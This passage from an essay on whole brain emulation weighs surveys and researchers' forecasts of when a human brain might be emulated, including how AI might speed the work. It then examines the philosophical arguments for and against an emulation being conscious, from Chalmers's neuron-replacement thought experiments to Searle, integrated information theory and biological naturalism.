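Sandberg's results depend on one researcher's guesses. For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie asked neuroscientists for theirs. Between August and October 2024 they emailed specialists in engrams, the physical traces of memories, and people listed in the abstracts of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Of the specialists, 33 replied (12.1 per cent), and of the conference group, 279 did (7.3 per cent). Respondents received gift cards worth $75 or $20, and 230 of the 312 finished the questionnaire.

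With response rates this low, the people who answered might be unusual. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for uploading had no special reason to reply. But the questions about emulation came late in the survey, and some of the 82 people who gave up may have found those questions silly. Kendziorra is also affiliated with the European Biostasis Foundation, which is concerned with preserving people after death. This could be a source of bias, although the survey's dates are not the ones a promoter of brain preservation would want.

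Respondents considered a brain preserved under ideal conditions by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, and estimated the chance that scientists could in theory use it to create an emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memory behaviour. The median answer was 40 per cent if scientists had electrical recordings only from other members of the species, and 62 per cent if they had also recorded from that individual's brain cells. The difference matters for uploading because nobody can make such recordings across a living human brain.

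The 40 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. The median answer was 41 per cent when respondents were asked only whether scientists could decode *some* memories from a preserved brain. Decoding a few memories should be far easier than emulating the whole brain, so the similar answers suggest that many respondents were giving a general impression of the subject. The answers about decoding also clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent, so their median doesn't represent either group well.

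Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues then asked for the years by which respondents were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of a species. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

If the chance of a human emulation rises linearly from 10 per cent by 2075 to 50 per cent by 2125, it is 30 per cent by 2100, halfway between the two dates.

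This number is very rough. Respondents chose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125, so anyone with a date between 2110 and 2137 in mind should have picked 2125. Similarly, 2075 covers 2070 to 2080. This rounding alone gives a range of about 24 to 40 per cent. The line also joins two medians that may come from different people, and confidence may not rise steadily between them.

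Still, the survey is the best evidence of what neuroscientists outside the small field of emulation expect. Most of them don't think the idea is absurd, and only about one in ten put the chance of *ever* emulating a human brain below 10 per cent. The survey also predates some of the advances in tracing and imaging that persuaded Schons to take emulation seriously.

### Estimates from the field

Schons's dates are much earlier. He expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a zebrafish larva or a fly, within three to eight years. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls this schedule optimistic and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. The costs could also be ten times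 higher.

The schedule needs money that nobody has promised. Schons wants about $100 million for the small-animal stage alone. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on how emulation and advanced AI might interact, guesses that worldwide funding for emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. At that rate, a $30 billion human project would take about a thousand years to fund. The memo also interprets Schons's late-2040s model as having fixed synapses and being unable to learn. That may be unfair, since Schons says an emulation requires plasticity.

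In May 2026 an Allen Institute article described human emulation as "likely a few decades away". This adds little independent support, because the article summarises the work that Schons led, and Anton Arkhipov, a researcher at the institute, co-wrote the 2025 report.

The neuroscientists in the survey gave a median date of 2045 for emulating even a roundworm, whereas Schons expects a much larger brain to be emulated by about 2034. A validated emulation of a fly or fish by then would be good evidence that the survey was too pessimistic. If there is none by the mid-2030s, Schons's date for the first human emulation should become later by at least the length of the delay.

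The earliest dates come from Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March 2026 that Eon planned to emulate a mouse within two years. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading?* called that ambitious "to put it mildly" and noted that mapping part of a mouse's visual system had taken nine years. The American government's programme aims to scan only a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, so Eon would have to build its emulation without a map of most of the brain.

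Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross goes further. He expects minds to start migrating to the cloud in 5 to 10 years, between 2031 and 2036, according to TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026). Eon was raising money at the time. Nothing known about scanning or modelling supports that timeline unless AI transforms the research first.

In September, IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) covered a new review of the technical obstacles to building a digital twin, a model of one individual's brain that can go on learning and adapting like the original. This is harder than building the generic emulation for which Schons gives a date.

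### Whether AI would shorten the wait

Many AI researchers expect machines to overtake human scientists well before any of the central dates above. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews predictions for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends centre on the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Forecasts have mostly been getting earlier, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved theirs slightly earlier again in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

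The 2047 date is hard to reconcile with the neuroscientists' 2125. Machines that outperform humans at every task would also be better neuroscientists, so if both medians were right, a human emulation would take them nearly 80 more years of research. The neuroscientists may doubt that such AI is coming, or they may not have considered it, since the question didn't specify what to assume. AI researchers aren't consistent either, as the survey that produced the 2047 date also produced a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that gap may reflect the time it takes to put a technology to use, but Sarma and colleagues also note that wording alone can move such answers by 10 to 15 years.

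The 2026 memo asks how quickly a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could produce a human emulation if it started tomorrow. Proofreading, experiment design and data analysis would take almost no time, which leaves the physical work:

- Learning the rules by which neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months. Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and the project would need at least two batches, one to derive the rules and another to check them.
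- Scanning a mouse, emulating it and comparing it with real mice would take 2 to 4 months.
- Preparing, scanning and reconstructing the human brain would take another 2 to 4 months.

Each step mostly has to wait for the one before. The durations add up to between 7 and 20 months. According to the memo, the very best case is about six months, and more than a year is realistic.

Even a year looks too short. Scanning a brain in three months would require about 64,000 of the faster expansion microscopes described earlier, and the world makes only a few hundred comparable instruments a year. Building them at that rate would take well over a century, so the schedule requires a huge new industry to develop while the neurons are still maturing. The memo argues that the instruments are simple and that factories could make them in parallel with the biology. That may be true, but setting up factories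 and suppliers and training technicians (or building robots) would also take time.

Testing is a harder problem, because an emulation can run faster than real time but the animal it has to match cannot. A mouse lives for two or three years, so checking that an emulated mouse learns and forgets like a real one throughout life would take about that long. The same check in monkeys would take decades. A project could skip these tests and accept the risk that its first human emulation would slowly go wrong. According to the memo, long-term behaviour is particularly hard to validate, and a cautious team might want to try monkeys first.

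Schons is more sceptical about how much AI can help. He expects it to speed up some steps enormously, but emulation research involves dozens of interdependent steps, and many of them consist of handling tissue, where chemistry and physics limit the speed. The work also requires lab skills that take years to learn, expensive equipment, and ethical approval to use human brains.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a 20-year programme is half analysis and half laboratory work. If AI makes the analysis a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up the laboratory work, the programme still takes slightly more than ten years. To finish it in one year, AI would also have to make the laboratory work more than ten times faster.

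Much of today's laboratory work is slow because the field has few people and little money. A superintelligence with robots and $10 billion could run thousands of experiments side by side, leaving only unavoidable waits for cells to grow, tissue to soak and animals to age. The memo's estimate includes little besides these waits, whereas Schons has in mind something closer to the present field with better software. Their estimates therefore conflict less than they seem to, and the memo quotes his argument with approval. A lag of 5 to 15 years between such AI and the first human emulation seems more reasonable than one year, because it leaves time to build the equipment and to repeat a failed animal test. If AGI arrives in the 2030s or 2040s, even that slower pace would produce a human emulation by the 2060s.

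For the claim about 2100, the difference between one year and fifteen hardly matters compared with whether AI of this kind arrives at all and whether anyone uses it for this purpose. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that it arrives by 2085 and, if it does, a 60 per cent chance that it produces a human emulation before 2100. Together those give 36 per cent. If the remaining 64 per cent of cases have the survey's 30 per cent chance, the total is about 55 per cent. That total is too high if the neuroscientists were already allowing for help from AI. The second 60 per cent is also hard to defend, because emulation would have to be possible and people who already had such capable AI would still have to want to spend billions of dollars on copying a brain.

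## The argument that a working emulation would be conscious

An emulation that ran before 2100 would add to the number of minds only if it were conscious. People who call an emulation a mind could mean any of three things:

- It behaves like the person whose brain the engineers scanned.
- It thinks. It has beliefs, memories and intentions, and these cause its behaviour.
- It has experiences. There is something it is like to be the emulation, as there is something it is like to taste coffee.

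Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience *qualia*. They use "zombie" for an imagined being that behaves normally but has none.

Engineers could test the claim about behaviour, with the precautions that the digital sphinx showed to be necessary. The claim about thinking would take little more to establish, provided that a belief is simply a state that stores information and guides action. The claim about experience is much harder to establish. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, pointed out that a complete physical description of a mouse doesn't seem to settle what it is like to be one, and that nobody has a "consciousness meter". The case for conscious emulations therefore rests on philosophical argument.

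### Functionalism and substrate independence

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is a state that injury usually causes, that makes people wince and complain, and that interacts with other states such as the wish for it to stop. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, compare this to defining a heart as anything that pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle or plastic. The internal effects matter as well as the visible ones, so someone who had learned to hide every sign of pain would still be in pain.

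Computational functionalism is the narrower view that the relevant causes and effects are steps in a computation. A functionalist can reject it by arguing, for instance, that pain has to act on real hormones. Chandaria and colleagues divide the computational view into three claims. The first two, which closely match assumptions in the 2008 roadmap, are that a computer could in principle calculate what the brain does and that someone could build a machine able to run the calculation. The third, which is the one that matters for consciousness, is that running the calculation preserves the organisation on which mental states depend.

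Many philosophers now prefer the term "substrate flexibility" to "substrate independence", which taken literally would mean that a mind could occur in any material. A puff of steam, for example, can't hold a stable pattern, so it couldn't support a mind. Substrate flexibility comes in degrees, and a conscious emulation requires only that experiences like ours can occur in a digital computer as well as in neurons.

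In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) stated the thesis exactly. A system's functional organisation consists of its components, the possible states of each, and rules for how each component's state depends on the earlier states of the others and on inputs from outside. The rules also determine the system's outputs. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they have the same organisation at a fine enough level of detail and are in corresponding states. Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences.

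The definition is close to the roadmap's strict definition of an emulation, which requires the model's states to change by the same rule as the brain's. A perfect emulation should therefore be an isomorph, as long as the computer has physical parts that play the components' roles.

Chalmers proposed the principle as a law of nature. He accepted that we can conceive of a silicon isomorph without experience, just as we can conceive of a universe without relativity, and argued only that no such isomorph could exist in our universe. Someone can therefore accept the principle and still think that experience is something beyond the physical world.

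### Replacing neurons one at a time

Intuition doesn't settle whether the principle is true. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China organised to pass signals as neurons do, and many people find it absurd that the whole nation would then have a feeling of its own. Chalmers replied that it is equally strange for a mass of neurons to have feelings, and yet it does. To get past this stalemate, he used a thought experiment about gradual replacement, earlier versions of which date from about 1980:

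1. Suppose that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person has no experiences. Call it Robot.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into Robot in small steps, each time replacing one neuron with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. The brain's functional organisation, and so the person's behaviour, would be the same at every step.
4. Because the person has experiences and Robot has none, experience must either vanish suddenly at one step or fade over many.
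5. Experience would not vanish suddenly.
6. Experience would not fade.
7. So the supposition is false. Experience would stay throughout, and Robot is conscious.

If experience vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron could eliminate a person's whole field of vision, and putting the original back would restore it. Chalmers objected that no known fundamental law has a jump like this. The surgeons could also replace the neuron a piece at a time, and then changing a few molecules would have to eliminate the whole field of vision.

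Chalmers argued against fading by describing Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe says that the players' shirts are bright red and the crowd is deafening, but he experiences only a dull pink and a distant rumble. He also believes what he says, because his brain is organised exactly as before. When people fall asleep, their abilities fade along with their experience, but Joe is alert and reasonable while being wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers thought it very unlikely that what someone experiences could differ so completely from what he thinks he experiences.

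John Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might notice that he was going blind and be unable to say so. Chalmers answered that a new belief needs something in the brain to hold it. Joe's remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, so nothing in his brain could hold the horrified realization that he was going blind.

### Switching between two circuits

Even if Robot is conscious, it might have different experiences, perhaps seeing blue where the original person saw red. Joe's experiences would then differ from the original person's less than Robot's do, and he need not be wrong about how vivid they are. Chalmers devised a second argument, "dancing qualia", against this possibility.

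Suppose surgeons replaced a patient's brain with silicon a tenth at a time, and an apple that had looked red ended up looking blue. At least one replacement must have made a difference large enough to notice, because ten unnoticeable changes can't lead from red to blue. The surgeons could install the silicon circuit for that tenth beside the neurons it copies, with a switch that puts one or the other in control. Each flip of the switch would change how the apple looked to the patient, from red to blue or back again. But the two circuits do the same job, so the patient wouldn't remark on the change or even pause, however closely they were watching the apple.

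Chalmers originally found this even harder to believe than fading. According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), he now considers fading the stronger argument.

The switch works only if both circuits run at the same speed, and an emulation might not run at the speed of a brain. Chalmers acknowledged this but thought it would be arbitrary for a change of speed to alter experience when a change of material did not. Surgeons could also slow down or speed up a version of the system to match, then run the test on that version.

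### Whether a chip could do exactly what a neuron does

Neurons respond to much more than spikes, which makes the second premise doubtful. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling gas that passes through cell membranes. A replacement chip would have to detect it at an impractical number of points. Some spikes also seem to protect the neuron from damaging by-products of its own metabolism, which would make signalling part of how the cell stays alive. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that a function limits what can perform it, and that these limits look tighter as neuroscientists learn more about the brain.

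In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) doubts that the notion of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense. Functional similarity is a matter of degree, and some process in the copy will always take a fraction of a millisecond longer. As surgeons replaced more neurons, these differences would add up, both inside the brain and in behaviour. Experience could then fade along with function, and Joe's condition would never arise.

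Chalmers replies that his principle covers only true isomorphs, so it wouldn't be refuted if silicon couldn't produce one. That is correct, but it gives little reassurance to someone hoping to be uploaded, because the principle then wouldn't cover an emulation that was merely similar to a brain. His better reply, which resembles the roadmap's answer to imperfect scans, is that a chip whose errors stay within the neuron's own noise does as well as the neuron reliably could. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change with use, so small differences compound over time.

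Compounding alone is not a serious problem, because two biological copies of one brain would also drift apart, and both would presumably be conscious. If the chips keep the brain working in a way that a healthy brain could, and Joe still sincerely reports bright red, then fading is nearly as hard to believe as it was with perfect chips. The objection is much stronger against replacements that are wrong in a consistent way, such as chips that never learn or emulations with frozen synapses.

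An emulation also avoids some of the chip's difficulties. It needs no sensors for nitric oxide, because the gas and the cells it affects would be part of the model. Including them takes more computing power and better measurements, which are engineering problems.

### Whether someone could fail to notice

Block says the fading argument begs the question. If experience depends on biology, then replacing neurons would change it, and we should expect Joe not to notice. Seth adds that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. The same objection applies to the dancing version. To notice that the apple has turned blue, the patient has to compare it with a memory, and the switch doesn't alter the process of comparison.

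People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that such patients have impaired reasoning, whereas Joe's mind is working perfectly well. Block objects that this counts Joe as healthy only because his functional organisation is intact, when the dispute is about whether that is enough.

Mogensen avoids the choice between fading and sudden loss. Suppose each experience *is* a certain pattern of brain activity, and the pattern has to occur in a brain. As chips replace Joe's neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that the thing in his skull counts as a brain. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue whose owners replace it bit by bit with gold. At some point there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze. Likewise, halfway through the replacement there may be no fact about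 whether Joe is conscious. He would then never be clearly conscious while mistaking dim experiences for vivid ones.

This reply relies on two assumptions that Mogensen admits are controversial. The first is that consciousness has borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. The second is that experience depends on the brain's activity as a whole. Otherwise surgeons could replace only the neurons for vision and produce someone who was definitely blind, definitely conscious and convinced that he could see. Mogensen shows that someone who ties consciousness to biology can answer Chalmers consistently. That weakens the fading argument a good deal but gives no positive reason to think that a mind has to be made of neurons.

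An actual experiment wouldn't settle the matter, because both sides predict that the patient will report no change, but it would probably settle public opinion. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains, few will seriously believe that these people are losing their consciousness.

### Whether the argument reaches ordinary computers

Replacing neurons one for one with chips would preserve the brain's layout, but running an emulation on thousands of GPUs would not, because each GPU would handle millions of neurons. The only things in the hardware corresponding to a particular neuron would be some stored numbers.

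Chalmers extended his argument to machines with a thought experiment in which a tiny person does the job of each neuron. The workers then gradually take on more neurons each, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one worker does everything. He argued that if the causal organisation survives among the marks on paper, so does the experience. It would belong to the whole system, and the worker would be only a go-between.

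Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a more direct way to replace a brain with software. Tiny robots take the place of neurons but only relay signals, while a computer elsewhere simulates the missing cells and the connections between them, until the whole brain is software. Shanahan supposes that the patient believes in integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on the physical causal structure of the hardware. The patient would still insist that he was conscious, although his own theory implied that he was not.

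Whether the causal organisation survives is disputed. In a brain, neurons physically excite and inhibit one another at the same time. Chandaria and colleagues point out that an ordinary computer instead moves data between memory and processor on a schedule. The simulated parts influence one another in the program, but the transistors don't act on each other in the same way. Neuromorphic chips, which keep memory and processing together, would be closer to a brain. Some of the experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) considered them better candidates for experience than brain simulations because the case for them rests on fewer assumptions.

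Functionalists can't solve this by accepting just any correspondence between a machine and a brain. If an observer labelled the molecules in a bucket of water cleverly enough, they might briefly match the organisation of a brain, but few people think the bucket would be conscious. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) therefore requires the organisation to be grounded in distinctions within the physical system itself, not in labels an observer supplies.

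An emulation meets that standard far better than the bucket does. If someone changed the stored voltage of one simulated neuron, the neurons downstream would respond as the model specifies, whatever labels anyone used. The memory cells therefore seem to qualify as components on Chalmers's definition, although they affect one another through the processor. Someone could reject this by denying that such indirect influence counts, but would then have to explain at what point in the doubling-up the experience disappeared.

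### The level at which functions must match

Every system has a functional organisation at many levels of detail. At the coarsest level, a brain is two hemispheres that affect each other, and plenty of unconscious things also have two interacting parts. So Chalmers required a level fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and guessed that single neurons would be enough. If he is right, engineers need no separate theory of consciousness, because an emulation detailed enough to reproduce all of a person's behaviour through the right internal processes would also reproduce their experiences.

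Chandaria and colleagues describe the problem in terms of coarse-graining, which means grouping detailed states that are equivalent for some purpose and ignoring their differences. A computer model of a hurricane can't make anyone wet because it leaves out the water, but a model of a pocket calculator can still add even though it leaves out the plastic. A simulation therefore preserves a property only if that property doesn't depend on anything the model leaves out. Comparing consciousness to a hurricane or a calculator doesn't show whether it depends on anything an emulation leaves out, because each comparison already assumes an answer.

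Consciousness might depend on behaviour, computation, the physical causal structure of the hardware, the workings of a self-maintaining organism, or that organism's dealings with its surroundings. A successful emulation on an ordinary computer would match the brain's behaviour and computation. It would probably not match the brain's physical causal structure, and it would have no living body to maintain.

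The relevant detail might lie below the level that an emulation copies. The consequences depend on what that detail does, and Schwitzgebel distinguishes two possibilities in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*

Some of the brain's abilities might depend on low-level biology that a computer would have to simulate to match them. An emulation that left out this detail would then behave wrongly, perhaps only after months or years, and its builders could look for what was missing. Adding it might take at least a thousand times more computing power, because the roadmap's levels below ion channels need that much. Seth describes recent methods for measuring scale separation, the degree to which a higher-level description can ignore finer details. Computers are designed to have scale separation, and researchers could use these methods to find out how much of it brains have.

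The missing detail might instead affect experience without changing what a person says or does, in which case no test of behaviour could reveal the problem. Adding detail to the model might not help either, if consciousness needs the real chemical and not a calculation of its effects. The fading and dancing arguments address this possibility, but they only make it implausible and don't rule it out.

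### The Copernican argument

A newer argument makes no use of replacement. In a draft from May 2026, Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, argue from the size of the universe. Their premises are:

1. At least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species exist at some time in the observable universe. These are species capable of complex communication, cooperation and pursuit of goals.
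2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of the species with substantially different substrates are conscious.

It follows that consciousness can occur in substantially different materials.

The first premise requires only one such species for every billion galaxies. In a recent survey, the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. To support the second, Pober and Schwitzgebel cite work on alternative chemistries. Life on Earth builds proteins from 20 amino acids, but thousands of other sets appear to have similarly useful properties, and in clouds of sulphuric acid silicon might play some of the roles that oxygen and nitrogen play here.

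The third premise relies on a principle they model on Copernicus's removal of the Earth from the centre of the universe. Without evidence to the contrary, we shouldn't assume that we are specially privileged among behaviourally sophisticated beings. If only 2 per cent of such species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be among them. They suggest that at least 20 per cent, or 200 species, are conscious, and it would be another odd coincidence if all 200 shared our chemistry.

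The appeal to luck is the weakest part of the argument, because only a conscious species could wonder why it was lucky enough to be conscious. The argument also assumes that there is no relevant difference between us and the other species, which a critic who thinks our biochemistry is special will deny. But such a critic should be able to explain why our chemistry produces experience when another chemistry that supports equally complex lives does not.

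Even if the argument succeeds, it only modestly supports the idea that emulations would be conscious. All the species it covers evolved, and none has to be made of computer chips. Of its two authors, Pober would assume that current chips can't support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to exclude them. Both accept the objections to neural replacement and allow that *humanlike* consciousness may need something very like human neurons. If so, an emulation might have experiences quite unlike those of the person it was copied from, or none.

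Their earlier paper, *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2026), also argues that outward signs of consciousness are poor evidence that a machine is conscious if its designers built it to imitate those signs. This applies strongly to chatbots, which learn from human writing, but much less to an emulation whose words come from copied brain circuits, unless its engineers have also trained the interface between those circuits and its voice to sound human.

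## Theories on which biology or hardware matters

On several theories, an emulation could say and do everything the original person would and still experience nothing. The theories differ about what it would lack. Engineers could supply some of what is missing, for example by using a different kind of chip, but on the strictest theories they would have to build something close to a living organism.

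### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument of this kind in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes, follows the rules and passes back symbols that happen to be good answers. The people outside think they are dealing with a Chinese speaker, but Searle doesn't understand a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning roughly as follows:

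1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough.

Searle called the brain a machine that thinks, and he didn't believe it needed a soul to do so. He held that it thinks through specific biological powers, much as a stomach digests through its acids and enzymes. He expected a computer model of a brain to understand and feel nothing, just as a computer model of a stomach digests nothing.

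The most common answer, the systems reply, is that the understanding might belong to the whole system of man, rule book and notes. Searle in the room does the job of a computer's processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand Chinese by itself. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

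This assumes that any understanding inside Searle's head would have to be Searle's. Suppose he had memorised an emulation of a Chinese woman's brain. If someone asked him about his childhood in English, he would describe his own. If they asked in Chinese, the answer would describe hers, and he wouldn't understand it. That looks at least as much like two minds in one head as like one mind following rules it doesn't understand.

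The scene is also a poor guide because nobody has useful intuitions about what such a slow process would or wouldn't understand. At one operation a second, Searle would need about 440 billion years, roughly 30 times the age of the universe, to work through the 1.4×10^19 operations behind one second of the woman's thoughts.

Other critics suggested a program that copied a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron, which is essentially an emulation. Searle replied by imagining a network of water pipes instead of a computer, with a man opening and closing valves in place of synapses. He thought it obvious that the pipes understood nothing. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz had made a similar point about a thinking machine the size of a mill, in which a visitor would find only parts pushing one another. But a tiny visitor to a living brain would find only cells passing chemicals to one another,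 so the same intuition would also count against brains understanding anything.

A simulation of digestion leaves out the chemical product, but an emulated accountant who added up a column of figures would get a real total. Remembering and planning seem to be like adding, so Searle's argument is weak against the claim that an emulation could think. It is harder to say whether pain and the taste of coffee are more like adding or digestion. Searle later restated his conclusion as one about consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his 1980 argument concerned understanding and doesn't directly support the later conclusion. He also never identified the powers of the brain that a computer lacks.

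### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory is much more specific. Tononi began with features he thought every experience has. Each experience is informative, because it differs from countless others, and unified, because a person sees a whole face and not a separate nose and mouth. He concluded that a conscious system must have matching physical features, so its parts must affect one another in a way that makes it more than a collection of separate pieces.

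The theory measures this with Φ (phi). To find it, a researcher works out how the system's present state constrains its own past and future, then cuts the system into parts in the way that disrupts this influence least. Φ is the amount of influence that the cut destroys. If two switches each copy the other's last position, separating them destroys all their influence on each other, so the pair has some Φ. If each switch copies only its own last position, separating them changes nothing, so the pair's Φ is zero.

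In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Tononi and Christof Koch, applied the measure to a computer. They compared PQRS, a network of four on-off units that influence one another in loops, with a basic 117-unit stored-program computer that simulated it. The computer always gives the same outputs as PQRS, but PQRS has a Φ of 391.25 ibits (the theory's own unit) and the computer's is below 6. Influence in the computer flows mostly in one direction, so a cut in the right place destroys very little. They showed that the mismatch doesn't depend on what the simulated network does, and concluded that a computer might even simulate all the neurons in a person's brain without having the person's experiences.

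Better software would not help because, according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer would probably break down into many parts with negligible causal structure, whatever program it ran. Under the theory's exclusion rule, only the grouping of parts with the highest Φ counts as a conscious entity. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) applies this rule to ordinary computers and finds that the highest values belong to individual logic gates. An exact brain simulation would then have a Φ of about zero as a whole, so there would be no single subject, not even a dimmer version of the person.

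Chandaria and colleagues point out that the computer in the PQRS example matches the network's outputs by a different algorithm, so most functionalists would already allow that the two might differ in experience. Functionalists and proponents of integrated information theory disagree about a computer that also reproduces the network's inner steps. On integrated information theory, reproducing those steps still isn't enough to give the computer the same experience, because the steps have to be physical interactions between physical parts.

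Under the theory, a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as a person if its circuits affected one another as neurons do. Neuromorphic chips are closer to this design than ordinary chips are, but many of today's probably don't meet the condition. Intel's digital chips assign thousands of simulated neurons to each processing core, which updates them in turn, so those neurons don't act on one another directly. A machine that clearly met the condition might need a separate circuit for every neuron and a physical link for every synapse.

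The theory accounts for some facts about real brains. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) says that the theory explains why the cerebellum contributes nothing to experience despite containing most of the brain's neurons. The explanation is that the cerebellum's circuits are modular and run mainly in one direction. The theory also fits the loss of consciousness in deep sleep, when cortical neurons keep firing but stop influencing one another in the usual way.

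The theory also has consequences that many people find absurd. One arrangement of six on-off units has a Φ of 11,452, about 29 times that of PQRS. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted this consequence. Anyone who finds it absurd has a good reason to reject the theory, or at least its claim to apply to everything.

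Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain. There are seven ways to divide four units into two groups, but about 10^90 ways to divide a worm's 300 neurons, and the full calculation has to consider much more. The conclusion about emulations is therefore extrapolated from tiny networks, though the reasoning behind it, which is based on how ordinary computers route their signals, also applies to large machines.

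The "unfolding argument" is more damaging. For any limited period, engineers could in principle replace a network that contains loops with a longer one that doesn't, by using a fresh copy of every unit for each time step. The outputs would be identical, but a network without loops has a Φ of zero. So someone with an unfolded brain would describe their experiences exactly as before, but according to the theory they would have none. Nobody will build such a brain, since an hour of activity in steps of 0.1 milliseconds would take 36 million copies of the original. The argument still matters because researchers find out who is conscious, and of what, mainly by asking people. If experience could disappear without changing what people report, as the theory implies, their reports can't confirm the theory. Its supporters answer that experience depends on what a system is rather than what it does.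 That is consistent, but it makes the theory depend heavily on Tononi's opening claims about experience, which other philosophers dispute.

### Biological naturalism

Biological naturalists hold that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a detailed case for this view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He starts from the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the predictions when they are wrong. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, such as blood pressure, but mainly to control them. A prediction of healthy blood pressure acts as a target, and the body adjusts to meet it. Seth thinks emotions and moods are what this regulation feels like. That would explain why they feel good or bad, while the things we see have shapes and positions.

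The regulation extends down to single cells. A neuron has to keep itself alive, and it constantly rebuilds its own molecules. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. Seth argues that in living things the machinery can't be cleanly separated from what it does, as a computer can from its software, and that experience probably depends on the living material. He adds that he may be entirely wrong.

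Other theories emphasise different parts of biology. The biochemist Nick Lane traces feeling to the voltage across the membranes of bacteria and mitochondria (the structures that supply a cell's energy). This voltage changes as food or oxygen runs short. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) relies on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that an organism produces and repairs all its own working parts in a way no mechanism can.

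Ned Block suspects that chemical signalling matters for consciousness. Comb jellies, which may belong to the oldest branch of the animal family tree, have an almost purely electrical nervous system in at least one stage of life. No comb jelly is a strong candidate for consciousness, whereas some animals that combine electrical and chemical signals are. This is thin evidence, since comb jellies differ from mammals in many other ways, such as lacking a large brain.

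Seth also draws on an idea from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Digital computers use a lot of energy to keep every bit exact, so that the same program gives the same result on any machine and can outlast all of them. Brains are so efficient that they can't work this way. If they compute at all, their computations are probably "mortal", meaning tied to the particular tissue that performs them. But this argument is about how brains evolved to work, and an emulation doesn't have to be efficient. On the earlier estimate, it would use more than a million times as much power as a brain, partly to keep every bit exact.

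### Whether a simulated metabolism would be enough

An emulation could include metabolism. The roadmap's more detailed levels track small molecules and proteins, and would require 10^25 FLOP/s or more. Whether this would satisfy a biological naturalist depends on why they think metabolism matters.

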